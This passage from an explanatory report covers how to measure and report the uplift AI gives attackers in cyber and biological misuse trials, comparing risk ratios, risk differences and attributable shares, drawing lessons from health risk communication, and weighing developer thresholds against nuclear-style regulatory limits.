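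Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. With the best AI of the time, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

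They measure AI's effects as ratios. Their "efficacy uplift" is the risk ratio, and their "volume uplift" is the total number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it. They compare the logarithms of these ratios to work out how much each factor contributed, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If AI doubled the number of attempts and quadrupled the success rate, losses would rise eightfold. On the log scale, attempts would account for one third of that increase and the success rate for two thirds.

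With the best AI of the time, phishing had the largest rise relative to its baseline, but AI could still add more dollar losses in a scenario with a smaller multiple and larger existing losses. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cyber crime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the figure were $300 billion, a ratio of only 1.1 across all cyber crime would add $30 billion a year, though few trials could distinguish that ratio from no effect.

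The model's baselines are a large weakness because attackers publish little, and mainly about their successes, while companies may keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations. Published figures for the same quantity often differ widely. Losses from existing cyber crime are easier to estimate than losses from an attack that has never happened, but the estimates are still far from certain.

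The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the human experts with simulated ones. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, the pattern suggests that better uplift trials would not settle most of the disagreement about harm, because trials measure only the probability.

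In two scenarios, expected losses fell when attackers used the AI of the time. The simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools would hinder attackers, but part of the fall came from the spread of the estimates rather than from any effect of AI. The baseline estimates included a small chance of very high values, which raised their mean. The simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges for attackers with AI, which lowered the mean even where the typical value had hardly changed.

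### The share of successes due to AI

There is one question that the risk ratio answers without any information about attempts, damage or the baseline. If people with AI have carried out some successful attacks, how many of those successes are more than the same people would have achieved without it? The attributable share gives the answer:

attributable share = (risk ratio − 1) / risk ratio

If the risk ratio is 5, then out of every 100 successes with AI, 20 would be expected without it and 80 are extra, so the share is 80%. Uncertainty in the ratio makes the share uncertain too. In the invented trial A, the interval for the ratio ran from 1.1 to 22, so the interval for the share ran from 9% to 95%.

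AI can account for a large share of an attack's successes and still add little expected harm. For both catastrophic attacks in the first table, 90% of successes with AI are extra, but those extra successes add 9,000 expected deaths a year for one attack and 0.09 for the other.

It is tempting to go further and say that, if a particular attacker used AI and succeeded, there is an 80% chance that they would have failed without it. That requires the assumption that AI never turns a success into a failure. Suppose that it does so for a fraction d of people. Without AI, p0 succeed, and of these, p0 − d would also succeed with AI. The other successes with AI are the ones that AI made possible, and their share of the total is:

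(p1 − p0 + d) / p1

If d is zero, the probability that AI made the difference equals the attributable share. Otherwise it is higher, because AI must have caused enough successes to make up for those it prevented. The attributable share is therefore the lowest value this probability can take.

The assumption matters less when the ratio is high. In trial A, 1% succeeded without AI and 5% with it, a ratio of 5. AI cannot spoil more successes than there would have been without it, so d is at most 1%, and the probability that AI made the difference is between 80% and 100%. If 4% had succeeded without AI, the ratio would be 1.25 and the probability could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

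Even when the ratio is 1, AI may have helped some people and hindered others. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for instance, the incorrect DNA sequences may have caused some participants to fail, while others may have succeeded only because they had AI. Comparing two groups of different people cannot separate these effects.

The attributable share also covers only attempts made with AI. If half of all attackers use AI and the ratio is 5, what would have been 100 successes without AI become 300, with 50 from attackers who don't use it and 250 from those who do. The extra 200 are 67% of the total. The share would be higher if some of the attackers would never have tried without AI. In Righetti's main scenario, where more people try and more succeed, the risk of an epidemic rises sevenfold, so six out of seven epidemics would not have been expected otherwise.

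## How to report uplift and set limits on it

On 19 October 1995, a British government committee warned that newer, third-generation contraceptive pills carried about twice the risk of blood clots of older pills. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot, compared with 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. The risk ratio was 2, while the risk difference was 0.014 percentage points, or about 143 extra clots per million women.

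Gigerenzer, a psychologist, cites an estimate that the scare led to 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year, which cost the National Health Service £4–6 million. He argues that the panic would not have happened if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase.

There is good evidence that the warning caused extra pregnancies. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, compared the five months after October 1995 with the five months before it, allowing for the change over the same months a year earlier. Conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by about 9% and births by 6–7%. Women under 25 accounted for much of the effect. A seasonal explanation is unlikely because there was no similar jump after October in 1996 or 1997, when there was no warning.

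It is less clear how the warning had this effect. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found that the number of women prescribed the pill hardly changed, and that the main change was a switch to older types. A study of official statistics, covered by The Independent, suggested that one in twenty users may have stopped. Some pregnancies may therefore have resulted from mistakes in switching, which can leave a woman temporarily unprotected.

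None of this shows that the relative wording was to blame, because nobody compared the warning with one that gave absolute risks. Doctors might have switched their patients anyway, since there appeared to be a safer alternative. But absolute figures would have made it easier to weigh the risks. Pregnancy causes more clots than either type of pill, so a woman who stopped taking the pill to avoid clots and then became pregnant had increased her risk of getting one.

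### How wording changes readers' judgements

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording by describing the same result to different people in different ways. The 2011 Cochrane review *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* combined 35 studies of health professionals and the public. It compared relative reductions in risk ("cuts the risk by 50%"), absolute reductions ("5% fewer people") and the number needed to treat ("20 patients for one to benefit").

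The table gives standardised mean differences, meaning the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive number means a higher score for the format named first.

| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of effect | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative and absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
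| Relative reduction and number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction and number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

If scores follow a bell-shaped curve, a difference of 0.66 means the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about 75% of those who saw the absolute one. Health professionals were as susceptible as the public.

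In a later review of more than 100 studies, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) also found that relative differences influenced people more than absolute ones. *Evidence based risk communication*, another later review, covered 91 studies and concluded that people answered more accurately when given absolute reductions rather than relative ones, and that the number needed to treat reduced understanding. The equivalent measure in uplift trials is the number of assisted attempts per extra success, so this finding is a reason not to rely on it, even though "one in 25" is easy to picture.

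Readers can mistake a relative figure for an absolute one. Gigerenzer describes a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third of whom misunderstood the claim that breast screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by 25%. Most of that third thought screening would save 250 in every 1,000 women, when the best estimate was about 1 in 1,000.

Describing the opposite outcome can also change people's answers. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* asked family doctors about a drug that halved a patient's risk of dying from heart disease over ten years. When the question described a 50% lower risk, 68% said they would take the drug. When it described a rise from 98% to 99% in the chance of avoiding such a death, 18% said they would. The second question both gave the two probabilities and counted survivors instead of deaths, so the experiment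 cannot show how much each change mattered.

Cochrane found no studies of policymakers and none that measured what people actually did. The closest evidence on policymakers is in *Evidence based purchasing* by Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995). They sent a questionnaire to 182 members of English health authorities, the bodies that decided which local services to fund. It described the same trial results in four ways and asked how willing members were to pay for each of two programmes. Members were most willing to pay for both programmes when the results were given as relative risk reductions. The effect was larger for breast screening, where the outcome was rarer. If officials respond to AI uplift in the same way, relative figures will sway them most on the tasks with the lowest baselines.

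### What medical guidelines ask for

The CONSORT guidelines for medical trials recommend reporting both an absolute and a relative measure for any outcome with only two possible values. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, which adapts the 2010 edition to that type of trial, explains that relative measures are generally more stable across baselines and so more useful for applying a result to other populations. Reported alone, however, they can make an effect seem larger than it is when the outcome is rare. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recommendation.

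Epidemiologists dispute whether relative measures are more stable than absolute ones, and the evidence that they are comes mostly from treatments that prevent bad outcomes. The recommendation to report both doesn't depend on the answer. If relative measures are no more stable, readers need both even more, because they can't tell in advance which will hold in a new setting.

The explanation includes a good example from a trial of two drugs given to hospital patients, which reports the deaths in each group (2,459 of 13,415 and 2,333 of 13,356), a risk ratio of 1.05 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.10) and a risk difference of 0.93 percentage points (−0.01 to 1.88). Without the counts, readers could not see that the difference calculated directly from them is slightly smaller, at 0.86 points. The reported difference is probably larger because the researchers used a model that allowed for differences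 between hospitals.

Few researchers follow the advice to report both absolute and relative measures. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews of published trials have found that only 8% to 20% report both, and the rest usually omit the absolute one. A guideline for uplift trials would probably need some enforcement, for example by journals or the governments that commission the trials.

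### How uplift results reach policymakers

Official reports and press coverage of uplift often leave out one of the figures that policymakers need. The UK AI Security Institute's multiple of almost five for writing a virus-recovery protocol came without success rates, so readers can infer only that at most about a fifth of people succeeded without AI. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues also gives its "4.16×" without success rates.

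RAND's summary of its cyber trial has the reverse problem because it reports gains without baselines. Even a reader who had good records of existing attacks could not calculate how much AI would multiply them.

A small difference can also mislead if it is reported without saying what is at stake. Hong and colleagues concluded that AI "did not substantially increase" novices' success, which is compatible with a gain of up to about 7 percentage points. That gain would be modest on a university practical exam but enormous if each success could start an epidemic.

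The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed worry about how policymakers interpret their results. Several of the nine problems the interview study lists affect both ratios and differences, though none is the choice between the two. One researcher said that model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, often leave out what participants did, such as whether they had a day or a week and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Success rates depend on such details, so without them a reader can't judge how much the trial's baseline differed from that of a real attack.

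Another researcher described a confusion between how well people use AI for a task today and how well they will use it over the next few years, as they get better at working with AI. A trial measures the first, but a government deciding whether a model is safe to release wants to know the second. Reporting both absolute and relative uplift does not fix this, because both measures come from the same participants at the same time.

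The researchers also stressed that uplift is always relative to the control arm's tools. One of them warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which a gradually rising reference point hides a large total change. Suppose 1% of people succeed with a search engine alone, and each of five successive AI models doubles the success rate. If each trial's control arm uses the previous tool, the risk ratio will be 2 in all five trials, even though success rises from 1% to 32%.

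To prevent such misreadings, the researchers suggested that studies state which technology AI is replacing and choose a control arm that suits the decision. One proposed asking experts and decision-makers, before a trial begins, what they think each result would imply for the real world. Recording their answers then would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

### Limits on the ratio, the difference or the harm

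A government or developer that wants to limit uplift has to choose which quantity to limit. The next table applies two possible limits, a maximum risk ratio of 3 and a maximum gain of 10 percentage points, to four invented results. The last two columns show the expected deaths AI would add each year if people made ten attempts a year and each success killed either ten people or a million.

| Success without and with AI | Risk ratio | Gain in points | Ratio limit of 3 | Gain limit of 10 points | Added deaths, 10 per success | Added deaths, 1 million per success |
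|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% and 0.005% | 5 | 0.004 | exceeded | met | 0.004 | 400 |
| 2% and 8% | 4 | 6 | exceeded | met | 6 | 600,000 |
| 30% and 60% | 2 | 30 | met | exceeded | 30 | 3 million |
| 5% and 40% | 8 | 35 | exceeded | exceeded | 35 | 3.5 million |

The ratio limit blocks an AI system that gives 4 extra successes in 100,000 attempts, but allows one that gives 30 extra in every 100. The gain limit allows the first and blocks the second. A limit of 100 added deaths a year would allow all four systems if a success killed ten people, and none of them if it killed a million. That limit applies directly to the harm people care about, but using it requires knowing the number of attempts and the harm from a success, which no uplift trial can measure.

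A ratio limit makes most sense when the existing harm is known and tolerable. If a type of fraud costs a country $1 billion a year, and AI changes only the success rate, a maximum ratio of 1.5 limits the added losses to $500 million a year. A ratio limit makes much less sense for an attack that has never succeeded, because nobody knows what existing harm to multiply.

A gain limit is easier to check in a trial, but the right limit depends on how many people each success would kill. With ten attempts a year and a maximum of 100 added deaths a year, the largest acceptable gain is 0.001 percentage points if each success kills a million people, and 100 points if each kills ten. No trial could verify the stricter limit directly, because by the rule of three, researchers would need about 300,000 people in the AI arm, all of whom would have to fail.

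Developers could also meet either limit through their choice of proxy task. The ratio can't exceed 3 if more than a third of the control arm succeeds, so an easy enough task guarantees that they meet the ratio limit. If almost nobody can finish the task even with AI, the gain will be below 10 points. Whoever sets the limit should therefore also specify the task, the participants and the tools in the control arm.

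Specifying the control arm's tools also prevents the boiling-frog problem. In the example of five models that each doubled the success rate, every model would stay within the ratio limit when compared with the one before, and the first four would also stay within the gain limit. Compared with a search engine alone, the second model would already exceed the ratio limit, and the fourth would exceed the gain limit.

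### The wording that developers use

AI developers mostly state their thresholds in words. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) quotes the company's policy at the time, which required stronger protections for a model that could "significantly assist" people with only basic training in science or engineering to get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.) "Significantly" could refer to a ratio, a difference or the expected harm, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a rise in the success rate from 0.001% to 0.005% qualifies.

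OpenAI's framework of April 2025 was similar. A model reached its "High" level for biology if it gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 came closer to a limit on harm because it referred to additional expected harm at a severe scale, but it gave no number.

Anthropic says it did not set a number because it considers the risk that AI will help people build such weapons uncertain and not yet established by evidence, and because it thinks no one can currently estimate the expected damage with confidence. Instead, it aimed to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. This is a reasonable response to missing data, and a made-up number could give false confidence. But outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed the company's decision, so they have little to check.

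Anthropic still needed numbers to interpret its trials, and the levels in its system card for Claude Opus 4 were mostly ratios of average scores. So a threshold written in words can become a limit on a ratio without any public argument for choosing the ratio.

Anthropic's approach counts only harm beyond what attackers could do with the kinds of tools available in 2023. This fixed reference point is useful because it keeps the baseline from rising with each new model, but recreating the internet of 2023 for a control arm gets harder each year.

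### How the US regulates increases in nuclear risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a numerical rule for small increases in the risk of a disaster since 1998. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies when the operator of a nuclear plant wants to change something covered by its licence, such as how often it tests a safety pump. The operator estimates how much the change would raise the plant's core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage the reactor core. The regulator then looks at both the increase and the plant's total:

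| Increase in core damage frequency | Is the regulator willing to consider the change? |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million per year | Yes, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year | Only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 per year |
| More than 1 in 100,000 per year | Normally no |

The limits are ten times stricter for accidents that release a large amount of radiation before people nearby have had time to evacuate. Besides meeting the limits, the operator must show that the plant keeps several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and must monitor the effects of the change.

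This rule and a ratio limit can give opposite answers. A plant with a frequency of 1 in 10 million could multiply it by ten, because the increase would still be less than 1 in a million. A plant already at 2 in 10,000 would normally not get permission for an increase of 5 in a million, although that is a rise of only 2.5%. The existing level determines how much further risk is tolerable, but the increase is always measured as an absolute amount.

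A similar rule for AI would limit both the number of successful attacks AI adds per year and the total number per year. In the hypothetical hard attack with ten attempts a year, AI raised the success rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, so the expected number of successes rose from 0.001 a year (one every 1,000 years) to 0.01 a year (one every 100 years). The regulator would compare the increase, 0.009 a year, with the first limit and the new total, 0.01 a year, with the second.

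To apply such a rule, the regulator would need to know how many people attempt the attack now, how often they succeed, and how AI would change both numbers. Nuclear engineers also lack a long record of core damage, but they can calculate its frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which they have measured for decades. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model like Righetti's, whose estimates are so uncertain that the same system could easily pass or fail depending on which estimate the regulator used. Unlike a model of equipment failures, such a model also has to account for attackers adapting to safeguards.

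The regulator would also have to define a successful attack. Core damage has a technical definition, but biological attacks range from a few infections to a pandemic, so there would have to be separate limits for different levels of harm, as there are for large releases of radiation.

Another difficulty is that many AI models contribute to the same risk, whereas a reactor's operator is responsible for that reactor's total risk. If 20 developers each released a model that added slightly less risk than the limit allows, every model could meet the limit while the total risk rose by almost 20 times that limit. The increase might be much smaller, since an attacker with one good model may gain little from a second. A regulator would have to track the total risk across all models and decide which developers may use the remaining allowance.

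### What a report should contain

A report on uplift should start with the number of successes and participants in each arm, then give the risk difference and risk ratio, each with an interval. If nobody in the control arm succeeded, it should give the lower limit of the ratio rather than call the ratio infinite. It should also describe the task, the pass mark, the time limit and the tools each arm could use.

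Authors who draw conclusions about real attacks also need to state the baseline they assume for the real task and the assumption that connects it to the trial. Both are judgements, so the authors should give a range and their reasons. Some of this may be too sensitive to publish. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested tiered access, in which vetted readers see more detail than the public. The counts will rarely need such protection, because a figure like "2 of 200" doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

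The invented trial A shows how such a report could look:

- **Result:** 2 of 200 people succeeded without AI and 10 of 200 with it. The difference is 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3) and the ratio is 5 (1.1 to 22).
- **Assumed baseline for the real task:** 0.01% of attempts succeed without AI.
- **If the risk ratio carries over:** 0.05% of attempts would succeed with AI. With ten attempts a year, that is one extra success every 250 years.
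- **If the failure ratio carries over:** about 4% of attempts would succeed with AI, which is one extra success every two and a half years.
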